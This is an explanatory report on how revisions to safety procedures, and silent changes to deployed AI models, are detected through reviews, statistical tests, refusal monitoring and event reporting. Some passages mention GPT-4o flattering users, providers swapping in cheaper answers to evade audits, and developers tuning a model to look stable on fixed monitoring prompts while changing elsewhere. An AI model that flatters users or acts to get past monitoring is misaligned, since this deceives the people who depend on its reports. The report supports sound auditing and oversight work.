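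A simple way to test a revised procedure, then, is to have a newcomer and a veteran each carry it out and compare what they do. If only the newcomer follows the new step, the veteran is probably working from the old text. None of this means that crews should be inexperienced.

### Whether a second reviewer helps

Adding a second reviewer is the usual response to missed changes, but it helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of changes. If their misses are independent, 9% of changes will go unnoticed by both (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first one missed, that doubles to 18% (0.3 × 0.6).

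*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) introduced a way to test whether people miss targets at random or because of the display. Participants saw 300 displays of letters, each twice, and looked for a T among Ls. The share of targets missed both times should equal the two miss rates multiplied together if misses are random, or the lower of the two rates if they depend entirely on the display. With clear letters on a plain background, misses were almost entirely random.

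However, misses are less random when some targets are hard. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in displays that mixed easier and harder targets, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. A change from "cider" to "beer" is presumably a hard target too.

Li and colleagues' model divides targets into a share *d* that the searcher cannot find, and the rest, which the searcher misses at random at a rate *s*. One search misses *d* + (1 − *d*)*s* of the targets, and two searches miss *d* + (1 − *d*)*s*². Li and colleagues tested the same person twice, so applying the model to two people goes beyond their evidence. If it does apply, and two reviewers each miss 30% of the changes and both miss the same 18%, then *d* is about 16% and *s* about 17%. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce the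 share that everyone misses from 18% to about 16%, and adding more, even up to ten, would barely reduce it further. If the reviewers' misses were independent, a third reviewer would reduce that share to 2.7%.

Studies of real pairs of searchers have had mixed results. Breast Screen Victoria in Australia has two radiologists read each mammogram and calls in a third if they disagree. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, doubted that this does much to stop readers from missing rare targets, because an earlier laboratory study had found that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Other laboratory studies have found that a second reader helps.

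Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. In a 2020 systematic review, Alain Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of this kind of double-checking, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

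In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Among these, the error rate did not differ significantly between doses that were double-checked and doses whose check was missing or incomplete. But the nurses checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose she had worked out. Nurses did so few independent checks that the study can't show whether such checks work. When nurses double-checked without having to, the odds of an error were 29% lower, but they may have chosen to do so when they were being careful anyway.

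Every airline flight has a second pilot who checks the first. Key Dismukes and Ben Berman observed 60 flights for a 2010 NASA report and counted 899 departures from procedure, of which the crews caught only 18%. Most were minor, so pilots may have noticed some and not thought them worth mentioning.

For document review, the arithmetic suggests making reviewers less alike before adding more. The second reviewer should not see the first one's notes. The two could also do different jobs, with one tracing each old commitment into the new text and the other reading only the new text and listing what it requires. Comparing that list with the old rule would expose a change that both might otherwise have missed.

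### Marking and explaining the change

An organisation can also make changes easier to find. The oldest method is the revision bar, a vertical line in the margin beside changed text. It shows where the text changed but not how. If the author deleted a sentence, the bar marks a paragraph that reads as though nothing is missing. Bars normally mark only changes since the previous version, so a reader who skipped a version will miss some changes.

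The best laboratory support for marking changes is the experiment in which a word on the screen named the changing object. Rensink and colleagues also tried misleading words that named some other part of the picture, and these slowed people slightly but not significantly. An incomplete summary may therefore do little harm to someone who keeps searching, but someone who trusts it will stop looking for other changes.

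Unlike a bar, a redline shows the deleted words, but readers still have to sort the material changes from the trivial ones, as they did with Anthropic's version 3.1. Heavy markup also makes the rule hard to read, since the reader has to piece the new sentence together from coloured fragments, so people who must follow the rule need a clean copy as well.

When everything is marked, readers eventually miss what matters. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of these decisions were correct, because the warning did not matter for that patient. But a doctor who dismisses warnings all day can dismiss an important one by habit. Similarly, the Air Canada crew's 27 pages contained the notice they needed among many they didn't.

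One solution is to give staff a short list of material changes and make the full redline available to anyone who wants to check the list. Jeppesen, which publishes charts for pilots, lists the changes in a line at the foot of a revised chart. But someone must decide which changes are material, and if they mistake a material change for a wording edit, it will appear only in the redline, where few people look.

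The short list should contrast the old rule with the new one. If a note said only that Meta has "updated its response to high-risk results", many readers would still believe the old rule. A better note would be: "Until April, a high result meant no release. Meta may now release the model if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower." A 2022 meta-analysis by Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera gives some support for this. It found that people learned more from texts that state a common misconception and then correct it than from ordinary explanations, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Most of that research concerns students and science, so the format might work better or worse in a briefing for a night shift, but it takes little effort to try.

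### Signatures and questions

Many organisations ask staff to sign a record that they have read a new procedure. The record is useful for finding out who never received the procedure, but it is much weaker evidence of who understood it, because staff can sign in a few seconds without reading it.

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. Almost everyone accepted the terms of service, and 98% missed clauses in them, including one that required users to give up their first-born child as payment. A nurse has more reason to read a new drug protocol than these students had to read the terms, but also has patients to care for.

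A signature works better when paired with a question that only someone who has read the new rule can answer. A good question describes a case in which the old and new rules lead to different actions, rather than asking "Have you read section 4?" For Meta's revision, it could be: "A model's result is high, and mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. Can the company release it?" Someone who guesses will be right half the time, but the organisation needs to find people who still rely on the old rule, and they will confidently answer no.

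Answering questions also helps people remember. In a 2006 study, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could recall. A week later, the students who had practised recall remembered 56% of the passage, compared with 42% for those who had reread it. Asking people about a change a week after it takes effect might therefore help them remember it better than a second memo would, and would also show whether they have gone back to the old rule.

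### Planting changes to measure a review

Reviewers can count the changes they find but not the ones they miss. One way to estimate how many they miss is to add some changes deliberately. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software errors in the early 1970s.

Suppose an organisation plants 20 changes in a review copy, and the reviewers find 14 of them (70%), along with 7 real changes. If they also found 70% of the real changes, there were 7 / 0.7 = 10 in total, and they missed 3. This estimate is rough because only 20 changes were planted. A 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%, which implies roughly one to eight missed changes. The full uncertainty is wider, because chance also affects how many of the real changes the reviewers find.

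The calculation also assumes that real changes are as easy to see as planted ones. If the reviewers' 7 real finds are only 35% of the real changes, there were 20, and 13 remain. Planting several kinds of change helps. Say the reviewers found 9 of 10 planted changes to numbers but only 5 of 10 planted deletions. If their 7 real finds were 2 changes to numbers and 5 deletions, the estimate becomes 2 / 0.9 + 5 / 0.5, or about 12 real changes, of which 5 remain.

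Airports routinely use planted targets. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was artificial. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) that many countries require the system, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

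Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve the search itself. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with a real target in 10% of displays. Students found more of the real targets when the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a planted target. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real one. If an organisation plants only altered numbers, its reviewers may become good at finding those but still overlook missing clauses.

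Planted targets can also lead to more false alarms. Chen and Howe compared planted targets with a second screener, keeping the workload roughly equal. The planted targets raised the share of displays with something to find from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, searchers found more of the real targets but also reported more that were not there, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Organisations that revise safety rules can tolerate many more false alarms than a breast clinic can, because checking one against the old text takes a few minutes, while a false alarm in breast screening can send a healthy woman for more tests.

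If someone forgets to remove a planted change from a safety rule, the organisation has made the kind of silent change it was trying to prevent. The copy with planted changes should never be the one published, and someone should compare the published text with the approved text before it takes effect. Telling reviewers that the copy contains planted changes is fairer than tricking them. Chen and Howe told their participants for the same reason, since a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

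### Reviewing changes written by AI

AI tools can produce changes faster than people can read them. Most of the evidence so far comes from software, where developers have long reviewed one another's edits with the changes marked. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed data on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more sets of changes, and reviews took 91% longer. These teams may have differed from the others in other ways, but one would expect a review backlog if AI speeds up writing more than reading.

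Reviewers also admit that they sometimes skip checks. In a survey that the code-checking company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to be correct, yet only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Both companies sell products that address the problems they found, so their figures deserve some caution.

METR's 2025 trial is more independent. In it, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The developers took 19% longer with the tools and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Newer models have overtaken those tools, but better models may make reviewing harder in one respect, because mistakes become rare targets when the AI is nearly always right.

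These studies measured how long reviews took or what developers said they did, not how many planted errors reviewers caught. They also concern code, which, unlike a safety policy, a team can run to see whether it works. If a company asks an AI model to tidy the wording of its procedures and the model turns "must" into "should" in one line out of four hundred, the reviewer has to find a rare, small change in familiar text. Before relying on such a review, the company could plant twenty such changes and count how many the reviewer finds.

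## How a change in a model's behaviour is detected

A developer can change how a model behaves without editing any public document, so comparing two versions of a safety framework will not reveal the change. People reach a model by name, through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and the company can replace the system behind that name without changing the name. To detect the change, someone has to ask the system the same questions before and after, and test whether the answers differ by more than chance.

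### What can change under one name

A deployed model is a stack of parts, and a company can alter each of them separately.

| Layer | What it does | A change that leaves the name alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | The developer trains the model further |
| Numerical precision | Sets how finely the computer stores each weight | A provider rounds the weights to save memory |
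| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Someone adds a line, as at xAI |
| Safety classifiers | Screen questions and answers for dangerous content | The developer makes a filter stricter |
| Routing | Decides which model or server handles a request | More requests go to a cheaper model |
| Hardware and sampling code | Turn the model's calculations into words | An engineer installs a faster version with a fault in it |

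Quantisation, or rounding a model's weights, is tempting because it makes the model much smaller. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits. The quantised model's answers are usually similar to the original's but not identical.

An alias such as "deepseek-chat" is meant to point to whichever version the company currently recommends, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that alias in nineteen months. A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version of a deployed model, often with a date in its name. But knowing the snapshot may not be enough to know how the other layers of the system are set up. For example, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply, so the same model can behave differently on the two services.

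### Testing an old version against a new one

Programmers check that an update has not broken anything by running a regression test, which repeats old tests on the new version. For a language model, it goes roughly like this:

1. Fix a set of prompts and the settings for sending them.
2. Collect answers from the old version and keep them. If the company has already withdrawn that version, it is too late to start.
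3. Send the same prompts to the new version with the same settings.
4. Score every answer by the same rule, for instance "refused" or "did not refuse", without telling the scorer which version it came from.
5. Compare the two sets of scores.
6. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

The test can detect only changes that its prompts bring out. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had begun flattering its users, and none of the company's release tests was designed to measure flattery.

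The number of answers matters too. Suppose the old version refuses 5% of harmless questions, and the tester wants to know if the new one refuses 8%. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a significance level of 5%, so the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, a four in five chance of detecting a real change of this size. The result is 2.8² × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.03², or about 1,055 answers per version. If the old version refused 53 times, the test would flag a change when the new version refused about 75 times.

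Detecting a smaller change requires many more answers. A rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,150 per version, because the formula for the number of answers divides by the square of the difference.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. A tester who asks 106 questions ten times each gets 1,060 answers, but they aren't independent, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, and the two versions get different questions, the standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, to about 5,800 answers. Giving both versions the same questions offsets some of this increase, since a question that tends to provoke a refusal from one version tends to do so from the other.

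### A hundred tests at once

A developer would want to test more than refusals. If it runs a hundred tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect five false alarms even when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%. A team that gets five false alarms with every update will soon stop investigating them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the hundred tests then uses a level of 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The stricter level raises z₁ to 3.48, so detecting the rise from 5% to 8% takes about 2,500 answers per version instead of 1,055.

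The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false instead of trying to prevent every false alarm, which suits a team that has time to investigate a few. Another option is to repeat any test that raises an alarm, using fresh answers. About one false alarm in twenty recurs, so a hundred tests produce 0.25 false alarms on average. But a real change has to be detected twice, so the power drops from 80% to 64%.

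### Comparing everything a model writes

Scoring refusals can't show that a model has started giving worse advice if it still refuses as often as before. An alternative is to compare the whole range of answers without scoring them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a two-sample test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Much of the later work builds on this paper.

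The test measures how similar answers are within each pile and between the two piles. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). In an invented example, the old version answers "I can help you" and "I can help there", and the new version answers "I cannot do that" and "I cannot do this". The answers within each pile match in three positions, but an old answer and a new one match only in "I". The distance between the piles is the similarity within the first, plus the similarity within the second, minus twice the similarity between them, which here is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. If both piles came from the same model, the three similarities would be about equal and the distance would be near zero.

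To test whether chance could explain a distance between two sets of answers, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups and measure the distance again, repeating this many times. If only 1% of the random splits produce a distance at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. Four answers are far too few for this test, but it does not require many.

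Gao and colleagues tested for changes by asking models to continue snippets of Wikipedia. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% for models that they had quantised or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their text). The same prompts also revealed further training on computer code, so the test need not cover the subject that the developer changed. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

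They then tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model) for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as another company's model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says no company saw the results before publication.

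The comparison with published weights and the rank-based uniformity test both work only for open models, which anyone can download. In the rank-based test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, the tester runs a trusted copy of the model and checks how the provider's words rank among the copy's own choices. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the only baseline is an earlier sample from the same endpoint. Comparing new output with that sample can reveal a change since it was taken, but not whether the model was right at the time.

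Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared the available methods and got weaker results. On smaller models quantised to 8 bits, Model Equality Testing had a power below 0.2. Part of the gap may come from their use of shuffling, which Gao and colleagues had warned can reduce power, and part from testing one subtle distortion instead of a range. Other text-based methods did no better. Programs trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time on quantised models, no better than guessing, and scores on standard exams barely changed. A dishonest provider could also mix answers from the real model with cheaper ones, and replacing a fifth of the answers was enough to escape the test.

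### Cheaper tests

Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities were the strongest evidence software can provide. Before choosing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone. For example, a model may output "yes" before and after an update even though the probability of "yes" has fallen from 90% to 70%.

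In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a very cheap test for changes in a model. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return and record the log probabilities. These vary between requests even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process many people's requests together, so the test compares averages over several requests.

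The sensitivity experiment used 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some barely different from the original. Results are given as AUC, the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking reached 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. It could detect a single step of further training, and running it hourly for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

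However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero, so the model should always pick the likeliest token. But when two tokens are tied, tiny fluctuations decide between them and the answer varies. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

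The tester can easily find these prompts by sending many short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. For each check, the tester then sends five of these prompts three times each. Three identical answers to one prompt would be weak evidence of a change, since a prompt with two equally likely answers produces them by chance a quarter of the time. Getting three identical answers to each of the five prompts would happen by chance in only about one in a thousand checks (0.25⁵). The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks.

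| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Whole answers and a reference sample | Median power of 77% against quantising and watermarking | Under $1 per audit | 16-bit versus 32-bit weights; many small changes |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year | Endpoints without log probabilities; changes that leave the first token alone |
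| Tied prompts | The first word of each answer | AUC of 0.9 | $2.20 a year | Endpoints where no tie turns up (22% of 131) |

Power and AUC measure different things, so readers can't rank the methods by the detection column. Model Equality Testing also looks better in the 2026 paper, where it reached 0.88 at $67 a year with the temperature set to zero.

Both cheap methods found changes in commercial services. Log probability tracking ran hourly on 189 endpoints for over four months and produced 37 suspected changes, none at an endpoint run by OpenAI. This was 42.8 years of monitoring in total, or about 375,000 hours, and an ordinary 5% test every hour would have given nearly 19,000 false alarms. The method therefore flagged a change only when the score was at least twelve standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. Two companies asked about earlier suspected changes said they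 could not share details, and two others did not reply, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real.

The tied prompts detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog, where it wrote that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a newer one. Anyone still relying on the old model had missed the announcement. The later survey of 131 endpoints left out expensive ones, which excluded many of the most capable models.

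Neither method can identify what changed. A new graphics chip and a new safety policy may set off the same alarm, though only the policy is likely to be a material change. Both methods can also miss material changes. A classifier that blocks questions about viruses will never act on the letter "x", so a developer could weaken it without either test detecting it. This kind of monitoring is best used to trigger a slower test with questions on the subjects that matter. Researchers are also working on partial changes, where only some requests go to another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models, estimates the share of requests that a reseller diverts.

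### Watching what models refuse

AI Watchman, a monitoring system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), tracks models' refusals on particular subjects. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, from gun policy to censorship in China. Every two weeks, it prompts models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each page and records which pages they refuse. The researchers fixed the version of every page so that an edit on Wikipedia cannot be mistaken for a change in the model.

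Refusals were rare overall, ranging from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But refusal rates on some topics changed sharply without any announcement from OpenAI. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%.

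These percentages are based on very few pages. The rise on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The researchers aimed for ten pages per topic, and if the Israel topic had all ten, its refusals rose from two to six. By a standard exact test, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Among 421 topics, a few will also jump by chance.

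Dai and colleagues knew that one answer per page was weak evidence, so they followed up the abortion result on GPT-4.1, whose refusals on the subject had also risen. They sent the page "History of abortion" 100 times, and the model refused every time. It never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. A single answer to a page like that depends largely on chance, so some apparent changes must be random. The reruns are strong evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages in September, but weaker evidence of a change, because nobody had sent the pages 100 times in August.

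The cause of the spike is unknown. The researchers mention a Texas bill on abortion pills, in the news that week, as a possible explanation, but they admit that this is speculation. The refusals may not reflect a policy, since GPT-4.1 gave length as a reason in about 70% of them, yet it repeated hundreds of longer pages. A spike on AI Watchman is a good reason to ask OpenAI whether a policy changed, but it is weak evidence that one did.

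### Testing a model against its specification

Testers check whether a model broke a rule by comparing its answers with the written specification, because a change in refusals does not show this. They take a statement from the specification, write prompts that test it, and have a person or another model judge whether each answer complies.

In 2025, Ahmed Ahmed, Kevin Klyman and colleagues used a system called SpecEval to check 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules. They used each developer's models as judges, because a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's own models judge it. They found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Another 2025 study, by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, gave twelve models questions that set two values against each other, such as honesty and kindness. OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's specification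 far more often on the questions where the twelve models disagreed most. However, the judges agreed only moderately, and some of the rules were ambiguous or in conflict. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the results are more informative about the method than about current systems.

A failed test can mean that the rule changed, that the model changed, or that the model never complied. A tester who has kept the model's earlier answers and the rule's earlier text can usually tell which. For example, if a specification requires a model to warn the user before deleting files, and the developer later changes the rule to require the user's permission, a model that still only warns will fail even though its behaviour has not changed.

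| Old answers under the old rule | Old answers under the current rule | New answers under the old rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The rule changed |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The model changed |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The model never complied |

The remedy depends on the cause. If the rule changed, the developer may only need to finish retraining the model. If the model changed, someone has to find out which layer caused the change. If the model never complied, looking for a recent change wastes time. The pattern may also be mixed, or the judge may be unreliable, so people should read a sample of the failures before anyone draws a conclusion.

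### Which model did the developer test?

Developers publish the results of their own safety tests, but these reassure users only if the model they get is the one that was tested. To examine whether outsiders can check this, Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026) used 29 questions to score nine developers that offer an API. The questions included whether a developer gives its models stable version names and whether it documents changes in behaviour. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

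None of the nine gave outsiders a way to link the model they were using to a particular safety evaluation. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not state which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the tests used the final released snapshot, though some of its figures on dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions. Users also cannot confirm which version answers them.

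This problem is partly contractual, because six of the nine developers have terms that forbid outside benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. It does not seem to be technical. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents, so a tester can return later and confirm that the version is the same.

The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still keep careful internal records. One person did the scoring, and the second author checked the evidence behind each score but did not rescore the companies. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which may have lowered the company's score.

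Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would oblige a developer to act after a change:

- a capability trigger, when scores on a set of tests shift beyond a limit, refusals change significantly or a new dangerous ability appears, which would require a full re-evaluation
- a drift trigger, when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a limit, which would require updated documentation
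- a component trigger, when the developer alters a part such as the system prompt, a classifier or the routing, which would require a logged disclosure within a set time

The component trigger is the most useful of the three for silent changes because it does not depend on anyone detecting a difference. It would have covered the edits to Grok's prompt. But it depends entirely on the developer's honesty and could produce a flood of notices about trivial edits. The other two triggers need numerical limits, and those in the paper are only illustrations. The limits should be based on the size of a change, not its statistical significance, since even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant with enough answers. A developer could also tune its model to behave consistently on the fixed prompts while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing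 the prompts regularly or keeping some secret.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A developer does not always know what it has changed. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, which Anthropic had not intended. Its September report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traced the complaints to three separate faults in the software and servers that run its models.

The longest-lasting fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated problems while most noticed nothing.

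On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's chips. It caused the servers to occasionally give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, and some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. At about the same time, engineers installed new code for choosing the next token, which exposed a hidden fault in the compiler for those chips. As a result, the system sometimes dropped the most probable token. The engineers had removed an earlier workaround for the dropped tokens because they believed they had fixed the cause.

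The model's name, weights and written rules stayed the same through all three faults. Chauvin and colleagues note that the faults went undetected for weeks. Anthropic had run its usual benchmarks and safety evaluations and had released changes to a small group first. It later explained that these tests did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared.

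Another reason may be that detecting such a small change takes a very large sample. Suppose a correctly routed request gets a bad answer 10% of the time, and a misrouted one 30%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.16%, and a test with the usual settings would need about 555,000 answers each from before and after the change to detect it. With 16% misrouted, the overall rate is 13.2%, and about 1,570 answers from each period would be enough. Methods that use few requests would also have struggled. Anthropic's API did not return log probabilities when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. If the system routed each request separately, a daily check of fifteen requests with tied prompts would have had about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server on any one day before 29 August. The chance of reaching one at least once over those 24 days would have been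 about 94%, but a single stray answer does not look like a lasting change.

Users had an advantage over any test, because together they sent far more requests and cared about the answers. But their reports were hard to interpret, because the three faults had different symptoms on different services and the complaints seemed inconsistent. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. The company promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, through a command in its programming tool or the thumbs-down button in its apps.

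## How missed changes come to light through event reports

An event report is a record, made by staff or an organisation, of something that went wrong or nearly did. The writer usually knows that something unexpected happened but not that a rule or setting had changed, so someone else has to connect the event to the change. The users who complained about Claude in August 2025 were in effect filing event reports.

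Take the plant whose pump procedure went from "every three months" to "periodically". A technician sees that the maintenance software has scheduled the next test for a year's time and reports that the test is overdue. Her supervisor opens the current procedure, decides that "periodically" allows a yearly test and closes the report. The clerk who keeps the old versions could have found the edit in minutes, but only if the report reached her and recorded:

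- the version of the procedure that the technician was using
- the date on which that version took effect
- what she expected to happen, and why
- what happened instead, and when

Reporters often leave out what they expected to happen because it seems obvious to them, yet it may be the only sign in the report that an older rule existed. An analyst can use the revision's effective date to sort similar reports into those from before and after the change. Suppose nine reports arrive over two years, with the revision halfway through, and eight of them come after it. If the revision made no difference, at least eight of the nine would fall in the second year about 2% of the time (10/512). Training in the new procedure might also have prompted people to report more, so the split proves nothing by itself, but it is a reason to compare the old and new procedures.

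### Pilots who report to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned only its own pilots. On 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew since 1976.

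The FAA funds the system, but NASA runs it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the private pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its role as an enforcer would have discouraged people from trusting the system. NASA (2016) quotes a regulation that bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and criminal offences.

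The FAA can still find from other evidence that a pilot broke a rule. It then waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the case involves no crime, accident or lack of competence, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The pilot must also have sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date he became aware of it or should have. A pilot who followed a superseded procedure may learn of the revision weeks later, and the FAA could argue that he should have known on the day it took effect.

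Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter to clarify something, which is the best chance to ask which version of a chart or procedure he had. After the analysis, NASA removes his name and other identifying details, returns the identification strip to him as proof that he reported, and destroys the original. This confidentiality encourages people to report, but it also makes it harder to trace an event to a missed change. Nobody can call the reporter with further questions, and the public database gives only the month and year of an event, so a reader can't tell whether something in the month of a revision happened before or after it.

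When a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert to whoever can fix it. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting, near a radio beacon called Gipper. The FAA found that a published chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for it, and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. Someone looking at only one chart would have seen nothing wrong. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, but it cannot order a correction.

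### Two layers of reports at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants report problems at two levels. Staff write internal condition reports about anything from a leaking valve to a step in a procedure that doesn't work, and a plant can produce thousands of these a year. Appendix B requires the operator to identify and correct such problems promptly. Few are serious enough that the operator must also report them to the NRC.

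eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* sets out which events do have to go to the regulator. They include a shutdown that the plant's technical specifications required and serious damage to a safety barrier. The operator has 60 days from discovery, the same limit as in eCFR's *§ 53.1640 Licensee event report system*, the parallel rule for plants licensed under the newer part 53. It must describe the state of the plant beforehand, the dates and times, the cause if known, and any similar events in the past. It must also explain how staff discovered each equipment failure or error in a procedure. The NRC uses the reports to look for trends, for problems that other plants may share and for early signs of something worse.

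Section 50.73 normally requires an operator to report that it ran the plant in a way the technical specifications prohibited, but not if a revision had made the practice permissible by the time anyone discovered the violation. This exception spares operators from reporting violations of limits that turned out to be too strict. It is hard to abuse because changing a technical specification requires a licence amendment from the NRC. An AI developer that adopted the same exception for its own framework would not need a regulator's approval to revise that framework.

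### What a count of reports measures

The number of reports ASRS receives can change without a matching change in how safe flying is. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. The 22-fold rise in the monthly average, from about 400 reports in the system's early days to 8,841 in 2023, also doesn't mean that flying became that much more dangerous.

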